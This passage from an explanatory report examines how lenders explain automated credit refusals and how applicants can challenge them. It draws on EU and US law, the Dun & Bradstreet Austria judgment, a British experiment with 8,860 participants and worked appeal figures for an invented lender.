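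Even a model that answered an officer's questions flawlessly would be limited to what the lender had on file. In the German severance case, an officer could not have learned from the model when the man's pension would start.

### What the applicant can add

Officers can learn very different kinds of information by talking with an applicant. *Making Sense of Soft Information* studied a credit union (a lender owned by its members) whose officers relied largely on what they learned through their relationships with borrowers. To measure that information, the researchers searched employees' notes for words about borrowers' friends, families, jobs and education, and words expressing feelings and personal assessments.

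An officer can check an applicant's new job against a contract, or a pension against a letter from the pension fund, but she has no such way to check a good feeling about the applicant. Documents can confirm most of what she needs to correct a flawed refusal. If the applicant's answer changes a figure the model uses, questioning the model becomes useful again because she can ask about the new figure.

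How much a conversation adds also depends on how much information the model already has. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides on the Chinese small-business lender, hypothesizes, but does not show, that a model with 20,000 variables leaves less for an officer to discover. Chen and colleagues found that half-hour meetings still turned up information that made officers' decisions somewhat more valuable. If the hypothesis is right, a bank with a short application form and simple rules should have more to gain from asking.

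### Time, polish and favouritism

The two officers at the invented lender have 294 hours a month. A five-minute call to each of the 3,000 refused applicants would take 250 of those hours, even if everyone answered the first time. The remaining 44 hours would allow 88 half-hour reviews. If 150 of the 300 flawed refusals were due to a missing fact, and every call revealed that fact, the officers would still have time to follow up only 88 of the 150. Calling only the applicants whose files look odd would take less time but would leave many of the missing facts undiscovered. A missing fact also often makes an applicant seem unpromising at first glance, and an officer who is short of time may spend less of it on such applicants.

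A lender could save time by sending every refused applicant a written question, such as whether they expect their income to change in the coming year, but written answers may be becoming less informative. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026), Cong, Guo and colleagues studied applications on a large online credit platform and found that ChatGPT made them better written and more appealing to human readers. In their models of lenders' decisions, its use also reduced the soft information that applications conveyed and led to more credit going to the wrong borrowers, probably because the texts became more alike. Lenders who adapted by relying more on hard information avoided some of the damage. Answers to a specific question that the applicant can answer with a date and a document should lose less information than open-ended descriptions of her circumstances.

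Conversation also gives an officer more reasons to favour some applicants over others. The Chinese officers were too generous to people from their own province, and a call or meeting can reveal an accent, a shared acquaintance or a likeable manner that the form leaves out. Applicants who speak confidently, or who know which facts matter to a bank, have an advantage over equally creditworthy people who do not.

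A lender can reduce this problem by asking every applicant the same questions and requiring documents for any answer that changes the decision. It can also have one person interview the applicant and another decide from the confirmed facts alone. But involving a second person takes more time, and a fixed list of questions covers only circumstances that somebody at the lender thought of in advance. A question about expected changes in income would have revealed the pension in the German case, but in a more unusual case the officer needs the freedom to ask something that is not on the list.

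## Explaining a refusal to the applicant

An applicant needs to know what the lender relied on before she can dispute a debt that is not hers or mention a pension that starts in ten months. If the lender tells her only that she did not meet its criteria, she has nothing to check. European and American law both entitle her to more. European law focuses on how a firm used her data, while American law focuses on the reasons for the refusal.

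### Refused a €10 phone contract

The leading European judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic to her. The bureau went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her, for example, that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

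An Austrian court ruled against the bureau in October 2019, and its decision became final. The bureau still gave CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, concluded that the bureau had done its duty, so CK sued again. The second court had good reason to distrust what the bureau had told her, because the score it had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her a bad risk for €10 a month.

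That court's expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The bureau would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could verify this information.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation. A firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how it reached the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow either. A firm can't refuse to explain a decision because its model is too complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

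In this case, "actually applied" means that the bureau has to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including why it differed from the favorable score CK received.

The Court also distinguished the explanation from the data. CK can use her general right to a copy of the bureau's data about her to check whether they are correct. Applicants may well need both the explanation and the data. In the earlier example, where a credit bureau recorded a €5,000 loan twice, a counterfactual explanation about income would not help the applicant find the mistake, but a list of her debts would.

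### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a firm's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A firm that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

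This means a lender can no longer withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret, although it may still persuade a court to withhold part of it. It also helps expose false explanations, because an authority that sees the real method can compare it with what the firm told the applicant, even if the applicant never sees the method.

The judgment covers decisions that are solely automated, which since the SCHUFA judgment can include a credit bureau's score. An applicant whose file an officer really reviewed can still get a copy of her data, but she cannot count on this right to an explanation. Enforcing the right can also be slow. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

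### When an officer took part

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this includes decisions in which a person took part. A bank whose officers confirm red results would therefore have to tell applicants what the software contributed, and a clear explanation would almost inevitably reveal how little the officer had added.

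It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, but it named only three sections of the AI Act, and Article 86 is in none of them. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 therefore still seems to apply to Article 86. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules take effect.

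The answer may make little difference to most applicants for now, because the amended Act keeps the exemption for systems already in use. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86 too, so a lender could probably refuse an Article 86 request until it redesigns its current model.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the argument in the legislative history of the 1976 amendments that people should learn, for example, that a lender refused them because they had recently changed jobs or already had too much debt. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot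 just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

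However, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the example of the duplicated loan, the lender could write "existing debt", which would be accurate and comply with the rule. The applicant knows she has a debt, so the notice would not prompt her to check whether the bureau had counted it twice.

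The commentary also has a rule for lenders that combine software with officers. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the score left the application undecided and an officer then refused it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. An applicant refused after a yellow result should therefore learn both the scored factors and the officer's concerns that led to the refusal. If a lender claims that its officers weigh every red file but its notices list only scored factors, the notices suggest that the refusals were based on the score alone.

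### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders using complex models that they had to give specific reasons for a refusal, even if the algorithm made those reasons hard to identify. Circular 2023-03 (2023) warned them not to tick the nearest item on Regulation B's sample checklist when the real reason was something else.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that it now wanted guidance only where it is necessary and makes compliance easier, that it was reducing enforcement, and that firms and consumers had no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and did not single out either circular as a misreading of the law.

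Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The commentary requires lenders to disclose the factors actually scored, with no exception for complicated models, which leads to much the same result as the circulars did. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from July 2026, but the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

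The main change is in enforcement. The CFPB said it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and leave more to the states and other federal agencies. It is probably less likely to act against a lender that sends vague notices than it was in 2023.

### A notice an applicant can check

Suppose the invented lender sends this letter to the applicant whose loan the bureau recorded twice:

> Thank you for your application. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a loan because you did not meet our lending criteria. We based our decision on an automated assessment and information from a credit bureau.

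She learns that software and a bureau were involved, but not what either of them got wrong. The lender could write this instead, using the simple model from the earlier example:

> We have refused your application of 3 November for a car loan of €10,000. Nobody on our staff read your application before we sent this letter. We used two facts about you. The first was your monthly income of €2,500, which we took from your application form. The second was your existing debt of €10,000, which we took from the credit bureau's records on 4 November. The bureau lists two loans of €5,000, both from the same bank and both dated 12 March 2025. We did not consider your savings, your past salary or any change you expect in your income. Our software estimated an 11 percent chance that you would not repay, and we refuse loans above 9 percent. We would have approved this one if your monthly income had been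 €3,000 or your debt had been €6,000. If a figure is wrong or we have missed something important, please write to us at the address below.

The two identical entries now stand out. If she expects a severance payment or a pension, the sentence about what the lender did not consider gives her a reason to mention it.

A lender might object that applicants could misuse such a letter. Someone who learns that €3,000 would have been enough may reapply and claim to earn €3,000, so the lender would need to ask for a payslip. Length is a harder problem, because a one-page letter cannot list all the inputs of a model that has hundreds. The lender would have to select the entries an applicant can check, such as debts, missed payments and their dates. The letter also combines the applicant's data with information about how the model works, and a British experiment suggests that the latter can do harm.

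### An experiment with 8,860 people

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people notice when an algorithm's credit decision is wrong. Most of the researchers worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. They recruited 8,860 British adults online and asked each to imagine being five different applicants. For each applicant, participants saw a profile, the decision and an explanation, and either accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers told them that the algorithm could make mistakes but the profile was correct, and paid them for each right answer.

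Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random:

- **Data list.** All the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants.
- **Main factors.** Only the data the algorithm used, with how important each item was and whether it helped or hurt.
- **Data and factors.** The main factors, plus their sources and the averages.
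- **Data, factors and rule.** The same again, plus the exact rule that led to the decision.

The five decisions came from a simple decision tree, which the researchers built from real credit records to predict missed payments over the next 12 months. One was a correct approval, one was a correct refusal, and three were wrong refusals. In one wrong refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, the algorithm used only debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

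The table shows the results for the data list and how the other explanations compared with it, in percentage points. Figures in italics are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Share of participants who | Data list | Main factors | Data and factors | Data, factors and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, average of all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | *+1* | *+1* | *0* |
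| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | *+1* | *0* | *0* |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | *0* |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which fact mattered most to the algorithm | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
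| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked taught people which fact mattered most and made them feel more confident, but it also made them worse at recognising bad decisions. This resembles He and colleagues' finding that people who felt they understood a model relied on it too much. A lender that judged its letters only by asking applicants whether they were helpful would choose the wrong one.

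Participants also had to identify the algorithm's role, which in this experiment was to flag risky applicants for a person to review. Only 46 percent of those who saw the data list got this right, and the share was 12 points lower among those who saw the rule. People who have just read an exact rule may assume that it made the decision. Outside an experiment, they might not think to ask what the human reviewer did.

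### Why knowing more made people worse judges

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. First, a mistake is easier to see when there is less to read. The explanations of the main factors left out data the algorithm had not used, so the false debt collection account appeared among fewer entries. Second, explaining the algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule, when they should be asking whether the rule makes sense.

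The second idea fits the larger effects better. Adding the exact rule to an otherwise identical explanation reduced challenges to the refusal that relied on one fact from 71 to 59 percent, and to the refusal that ignored relevant facts from 36 to 31 percent. In both cases the algorithm had followed its rule. The evidence for the first idea is thin. It rests on a benefit of only two points, and people did about as well when the researchers added sources and averages to the main factors, although this gave them more to read. Belton and colleagues call both ideas speculative because they did not design the experiment to test them.

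Everyone could see the £280,000 income in the applicant's profile. Explanations that listed only the data the algorithm used should have made it easier to notice that the income was missing from that data, yet the people who saw them were less likely to object.

### How far the results reach

Three of the four refusals in the experiment were wrong, a far higher share than a lender could sustain. A participant who accepted the one approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80 percent, more than any group that was shown how the algorithm worked. Participants did not simply challenge every refusal, since about 94 percent in every group accepted the correct one. But only one refusal was correct, and it may have been an easy case.

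The applicants were hypothetical and the model was much simpler than many that lenders use. In the two cases of faulty logic, a refusal counted as wrong because it conflicted with the researchers' prediction of missed payments, which participants couldn't check. A lender might also have other reasons to refuse someone with a recent debt collection account, whatever their income. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show that the data list is better than no explanation. All four explanations were tables, and charts might have worked differently.

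Real applicants could do better or worse than the participants. They know their own finances and have more at stake, so they may spot a false debt more easily. But they may also be upset, in a hurry or reluctant to argue with a bank, and writing a letter about an error takes more effort than recognising it.

### Different errors need different explanations

To catch **wrong data**, an applicant needs the recorded value, its source and its date. She is often the best person to check these, and she can do so without understanding the model. In the experiment, more than nine in ten people found this kind of error with every explanation, so the lender's main task is to show the entries. The American notice that says only "existing debt" gives no value, source or date.

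A **missing fact** is harder for the applicant to spot, because it won't appear in a list of the data used. She needs to know what the lender considered and to be asked directly what it left out. The experiment did not quite test this, because the £280,000 income was on record and the algorithm failed to use it, whereas the severance pay in the German case never reached the system. Still, it is discouraging that only about half of the participants objected even with the best explanation.

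If the model's logic is faulty, an applicant who reads an explanation of it may still believe that she was properly refused. If she objects, Freiesleben and colleagues' argument applies, because an odd explanation cannot prove that the decision in her case was wrong. Regulators and auditors who can compare thousands of decisions are better placed to find such faults.

At the invented lender, the choice of letter could affect how many applicants notice a flawed refusal. Suppose half of its 300 flawed refusals come from wrong data and half from a missing fact, and that applicants notice these errors as often as participants in the experiment noticed wrong data and ignored facts. About 215 of the 300 would realise that something was wrong if they received the data list, and about 185 if they received the full explanation including the rule. If 6 percent of the 2,700 soundly refused applicants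 also thought the lender had made a mistake, as in the experiment, they would add about 160 unfounded objections with either letter.

The rewritten notice therefore puts the data and the omissions first. Its paragraph about the 9 percent cut-off is the riskiest part, because a reader may check only that 11 is more than 9. The lender could move that paragraph to a second page or send it only after the applicant has confirmed her data, but would still have to provide it if she exercised her European right to an explanation. Nobody has tested either version. A British lender would have reason to test them, because the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make good decisions.

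## Challenging a refusal

The applicant now has a letter that lists her €5,000 loan twice, so she can see the credit bureau's mistake. To get her car loan, she still has to persuade the bureau to correct its record and the lender to reconsider her application.

### Contestation and recourse

In its letter, the lender said it would have approved her with a monthly income of €3,000 or a debt of €6,000. She could earn another €500 a month or pay off €4,000, then apply again. Changes an applicant can make to her own situation to be approved later are called recourse. She could instead challenge the original decision as wrong, which is called contestation, by telling the lender that the second loan does not exist. Once the lender corrects her debt, her estimated risk falls below the cut-off, and she qualifies without changing her situation.

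If she followed the recourse advice, she would spend €4,000 making up for the bureau's mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse, which assumes that the decision was valid, from contestation, which starts from the possibility that it was not. Huang and Grote add that the lender has no reason to mind an applicant improving her finances, but it may prefer that she not discover its error, because she could then lose trust in it or bring a claim.

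Some applicants can choose between recourse and contesting the refusal. The German customer with the severance pay could wait ten months for his pension to start, or send the bank his pension letter now. An applicant whose correct data put her at 11 percent has only recourse, unless she wants to argue that the 9 percent cut-off is too strict.

### Correcting the record

An applicant whose data are wrong usually starts by asking the organization that holds them to correct them. The GDPR lets her require the credit bureau and the lender to correct inaccurate data, normally within a month. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally gives a bureau 30 days to investigate a dispute. A correction at the bureau does not reopen the lender's decision, so she has to ask the lender to process her application again.

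The best figures on such disputes come from a 2012 report to Congress, for which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 1,001 people check their credit reports with a trained helper. About a quarter found an error that might matter and disputed it. Of these people, roughly four in five had at least one report changed by the bureaus, and about half ended up with a different credit score. Most people have no helper, so the study is better evidence of how disputes end than of how many people start one.

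A changed report can still be wrong. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes the bureaus had not fully resolved. Nearly 70 percent still believed some of the disputed information was inaccurate, and about half of that group planned to drop the dispute.

The CFPB sued the credit bureau Experian in January 2025 over what it called sham investigations. The complaint alleged that Experian did not pass on all the relevant information in consumers' disputes to the firms that had supplied the data, and that it accepted those firms' answers uncritically, even when they were improbable. Experian rejected the allegations. Such a practice would be only a token review of the data, because the firm that supplied them would in effect decide whether they were wrong.

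### Asking the lender to reconsider

An applicant can also ask the lender to look again. At the German banks, this is one of the few ways to get a person to read a red file. Unless the law requires otherwise, the lender decides whether and how to reconsider, and may simply rerun the software.

British banks provide some evidence of what happens when lenders reconsider refusals. From 2011, the largest banks let small firms appeal against refused loans, and an independent reviewer, Russel Griggs, monitored the process. Griggs reported that in the first year the banks reversed about four in ten of the refusals that firms appealed. Firms with a good case were presumably more likely to appeal, so this figure can't be applied to all refusals. The banks also knew that Griggs was checking, whereas a consumer who asks a lender to reconsider a car loan usually has no independent reviewer.

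### The right to a review in the Consumer Credit Directive

The EU made reconsideration a right in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), usually called the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18 lets a consumer obtain human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of her "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Guillem Izquierdo's *Los derechos del consumidor* divides this intervention into three safeguards: the consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

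This right covers more refusals than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applies even when an officer took a real part in the decision. It also covers simple rule-based software, which the AI Act exempts.

The directive covers fewer kinds of loan, however, because it excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. It covers the €10,000 car loan, but the German parents on parental leave who wanted to finance a home would probably have to rely on other laws.

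The lender does not have to change its decision. Under the directive's preamble (Council of the EU, 2023), a review "should not necessarily lead to the granting of credit", and a lender may turn down someone it has assessed as creditworthy. A lender could therefore admit that the second loan never existed, lower the applicant's estimated risk to 8.5 percent and still refuse her, as long as it did not discriminate. But if the assessment indicates that she is unlikely to repay, the lender may not give her the loan, however sympathetic the reviewer is.

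Article 18 requires the lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information, verified where necessary, and not on credit history alone. A reviewer who ignored a bank statement showing a single loan would have trouble defending the result. But the article sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different person to carry it out. It does not mention the reviewer's authority, competence or time, which are among the conditions for meaningful review. A lender could plausibly comply by having an officer spend two minutes confirming the refusal, unless national law or a court requires more.

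Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Austria did so through a new consumer credit act, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the country's retail association, the Handelsverband. On 2 October 2026, Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Brussels had given Spain two months to adapt its law. Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that the November date then passed without the reform. Until Spain passes it, applicants there have to rely mainly on the GDPR, because a directive generally does not bind private firms until a country writes it into national law.

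### Ombudsmen, regulators and courts

If the lender will not change its decision, an applicant can complain to an outside body. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service handles consumers' complaints for free, and its decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it. In recent years it has upheld roughly a third of the complaints it resolved. That figure covers all kinds of financial products, and many of the credit complaints come from borrowers who say the lender should have refused them. It is therefore a poor guide to how often a wrongly refused applicant would win.

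A data protection authority can order a lender to correct or explain its data, but it does not decide who gets a loan. A court can do more, but enforcing a right there can take years, as it did in CK's case against the Austrian credit bureau, so it is little help to someone who needs a car soon.

### What an applicant has to prove

Three papers from 2026 argue that applicants need more than an explanation to challenge a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that an odd explanation cannot prove a particular refusal wrong. They want lenders to give applicants the data used about them, a measure of how much equally good models disagree about them, a chance to run the model on other inputs, and a way to submit facts the model did not use.

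They say the GDPR arguably grants all four already. Applicants have a right to their data, and Article 22 lets them express their point of view on a solely automated decision. The other two depend on a generous reading of the right to an explanation. The counterfactual explanation the Court of Justice suggested for CK would give her much less than a chance to run the model herself.

Even with all four rights, an applicant will find it harder to challenge a refusal over a missing fact than over a wrong one, because the lender cannot simply rerun its model. Freiesleben and colleagues note that she must explain why the new fact changes her risk enough to matter. This often leads to a negotiation, which favours people who argue well.

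The claim that explanations are not enough applies to explanations without evidence, such as an American notice that gives only "existing debt" as the reason. Most participants in the British experiment did spot the wrong data, but their explanations included the recorded data, which they could compare with a correct profile.

### Which challenges a counterfactual supports

Huang and Grote ask less of an explanation. They count a decision as contestable once the applicant has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence is not enough to overturn the decision. This largely explains why they find some use in counterfactual explanations, while Freiesleben and colleagues, who want grounds for a reversal, find almost none. They consider three kinds of challenge.

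One ground for challenging a refusal is discrimination. If an applicant learns that the lender would have approved her had she been white, she has good grounds to demand a review. But a lender can rarely produce this counterfactual. The Consumer Credit Directive bars data on ethnicity from the assessment, and if a model has no field for ethnicity, changing the applicant's ethnicity alone doesn't change the result. The model could still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes. A model may also treat an applicant worse only for a combination of characteristics, so the number of counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Taken singly or in combination, three suspect characteristics produce seven counterfactuals, and ten produce 1,023.

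An applicant can also argue that a pattern that holds for most people does not hold for her. In Huang and Grote's example, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. Huang and Grote worry that recognizing such an exception takes expert knowledge, though it may take less in lending. If the German customer with the severance pay had learned that a regular income would have changed the result, he would have known at once what to tell the bank.

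The third challenge concerns wrong data. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but one about anything else would not. The same is true of the duplicated loan, so a lender that didn't want to hear from the applicant could send her only the counterfactual about income. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler remedy, which is to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

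### Evidence in 168 legal cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) makes the broadest argument for rights to evidence. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries, in fields ranging from credit to criminal justice, and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system. Full access meant having the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. By the time of the study, 120 disputes had ended.

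| Challengers' access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Explanations made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. Challengers with evidence succeeded about 94 percent of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. The four challenges made with a detailed explanation but no evidence all failed.

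Stewart accepts that these figures do not show that evidence wins cases. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers who made specific, testable claims as having partial access and those whose claims stayed general as having none. This adds to the problem because a well-argued case was more likely to be recorded as one with evidence. Stewart alone classified the cases, and the paper's tables are inconsistent on whether seven or eight challengers lost despite having access.

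Stewart attributes six of those losses, all in suits against online platforms, to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Courts dismissed several of these suits, including *Force v. Facebook* and *Herrick v. Grindr*, before the plaintiffs could demand documents, so recording them as cases with full access looks mistaken. The sample is also very different from ordinary challenges to a credit refusal, because government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the 109 resolved cases in which challengers had evidence.

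The argument does not depend on these numbers. A challenge should fail because the evidence does not support it, not because the challenger could not get any. Stewart exaggerates in claiming that American credit law provides no way to verify a decision, since a refused applicant can obtain her credit report and dispute its entries. But she cannot find out whether correcting an entry would have changed the result.

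Stewart also lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The table applies them to the duplicated loan and to the Consumer Credit Directive.

| Where the challenge breaks down | How it would happen to this applicant | What Article 18 offers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | She learns only that she did not meet the criteria | An explanation on request |
| Explanation without evidence | She learns that debt was the reason, but not which debts | No right to test the model; the GDPR gives her the data |
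| Evidence without a forum | She has a bank statement and nobody to send it to | A review, and notice of how to ask for it |
| A forum without standards | The reviewer may accept or ignore the statement | Accurate information, but no test for when to reverse |
| Standards without a remedy | The lender admits the error and still refuses | No right to the loan |

### Letting the applicant run the model

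All three papers propose letting applicants query the model. In Stewart's proposal, the most detailed, a refused applicant would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the same model. She could then enter changed data up to 50 times and see how the score changes. If a change that should not matter, such as a different spelling of a name, turned the refusal into an approval, she would have grounds for an appeal and the firm would have to justify the difference.

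Credit models mostly use numbers, most of which should affect the decision, so the tool's main use in lending would be to rerun an application with the right figures. The applicant with the duplicated loan would enter a debt of €5,000, see the result change to an approval, and send the lender that result with her bank statement. She needs the statement as well because the result doesn't prove how much she owes. The tool would not help an applicant whose pension has no field in the model.

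Contrary to Stewart's view, the limit of 50 queries would not stop people from mapping the simple model in these examples, though it may protect a complicated one. The simple model has only three unknown numbers (a starting value and one weight each for income and debt), so three well-chosen queries would reveal it completely. A linear model with 20 inputs would take 21. A lender could reduce the risk by showing only approval or refusal, or by accepting only changes that the applicant can document.

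Huang and Grote point out that many applicants would not know what to ask. They propose case workers who understand both lending and the model to help people use a limited number of queries well. This would make the tool more useful to those who need it most, but also far more expensive than sending a letter.

### Perceived fairness

Lenders may offer appeals to correct mistakes and to make their decisions seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of explanations, human oversight and contestability in an experiment where 267 people judged a loan-approval process. People rated the information they received as fairer when they were given explanations, and the procedure as fairer when the decision could be contested. Both explanations and contestability made the process seem fairer overall. The researchers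 found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

The study measured perceptions of a hypothetical scenario, so it cannot show whether any of the three would correct a wrong refusal. A lender could presumably earn the same approval by offering an appeal that never succeeds, at least until applicants found out. Dropping human review because it did not impress the participants would also be wrong, since an officer who finds a duplicated loan helps the applicant even if her presence doesn't make the process feel fairer.

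### From 300 flawed refusals to about five corrections

With the best explanation from the British experiment, roughly 214 of the 300 applicants who received flawed refusals from the hypothetical lender would realise that something was wrong. Of these, 138 would notice incorrect data and about 76 would notice a missing fact.

The calculation needs two more rates, both assumed here. If 5 percent of applicants who notice an error challenge it, the lender receives about 11 justified appeals. If half of these succeed, the lender corrects about 5 of its 300 flawed refusals.

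There is some evidence on how often challenges succeed. In the FTC study, the bureaus changed a report for about 80 percent of the people who disputed one, and British banks reversed about 40 percent of the refusals that small firms appealed. Using 80 percent for wrong data and 40 percent for missing facts raises the number of corrections from 5 to 7. Neither figure fits exactly, because a bureau can change a report without fixing the error that mattered, and some of the small firms presumably had no good case. Firms with a good case may have won more than 40 percent of their appeals.

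No comparable figure exists for how many refused borrowers appeal, but American health insurance offers a rough check. The health policy organisation KFF found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims, and that insurers reversed 44 percent of the denials that were appealed. At the invented lender, about 160 correctly refused applicants would also suspect a mistake. If 5 percent of them appealed too, the lender would receive about 19 appeals in all, or 0.6 percent of its 3,000 refusals. The assumed 5 percent is therefore not obviously too low.

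The table varies the share of suspicious applicants who appeal and allows half an hour for each appeal.

| Share who appeal | Appeals a month | Corrected if half of justified appeals succeed | Corrected at 80% and 40% | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 hours |
| 5% | 19 | 5 | 7 | 9 hours |
| 20% | 75 | 21 | 28 | 38 hours |
| 100% | 377 | 107 | 141 | 188 hours |

Better reviewers alone would not help much. If the lender upheld every justified appeal but only 5 percent of applicants who suspected a mistake appealed, it would correct 11 flawed refusals. Making appeals easier could achieve more. For instance, the lender could include a reply form in the refusal letter that lists the recorded debts and has space to note anything missing. The directive requires lenders to tell people how to contest a refusal, which may raise the share who appeal, though nobody can yet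 know by how much.

Appeals also make good use of officers' time. If everyone who suspected a mistake appealed, more than half of the appealed files would contain a flawed refusal, compared with one in ten of the red files overall. The lender's two officers could spend half an hour on each of the 377 appeals and still have more than 100 hours left. But they would never see the roughly 86 flawed refusals that applicants had not noticed.

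The lender's success rate on appeal would reveal little about any of this. If the lender reversed 5 of 19 appealed refusals, it could report that it had been right in about three quarters of them, even though 295 flawed refusals would remain in place.

### How one appeal can help many applicants

Counting only the appellants' own files may undervalue appeals, because one appeal can expose a fault that affects many people. Suppose the bureau's software duplicates every loan from one bank, causing 60 of the lender's flawed refusals each month. If 92 percent of these applicants notice the error and 5 percent of those appeal, each of the 60 has a 4.6 percent chance of appealing. The chance of at least one appeal that month is 1 − 0.954⁶⁰, or about 94 percent. If only half of the appeals succeed, the chance of at least one success is still about 75 percent.

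One successful appeal could then lead to 60 corrections, but only if the officer asks why the loan appeared twice and the lender searches its other refusals for the same pattern. If she corrects only that file, the other 59 applicants remain refused. Article 18 of the directive does not require the lender to search.

A hiring case that Stewart discusses shows how much one person can uncover. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. According to the commission, one rejected applicant had applied again with the same details but a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

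Many errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, affect only one person, and correcting them helps nobody else. Missing facts are often less specific to one person. Few applicants have a pension that starts in exactly ten months, but many expect some change in income, and an appeal from one of them could prompt the lender to add a question about it to the form. That would also help people who never appeal, provided somebody with the power to change the form hears about the appeal.

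## Who is legally responsible for a wrong decision

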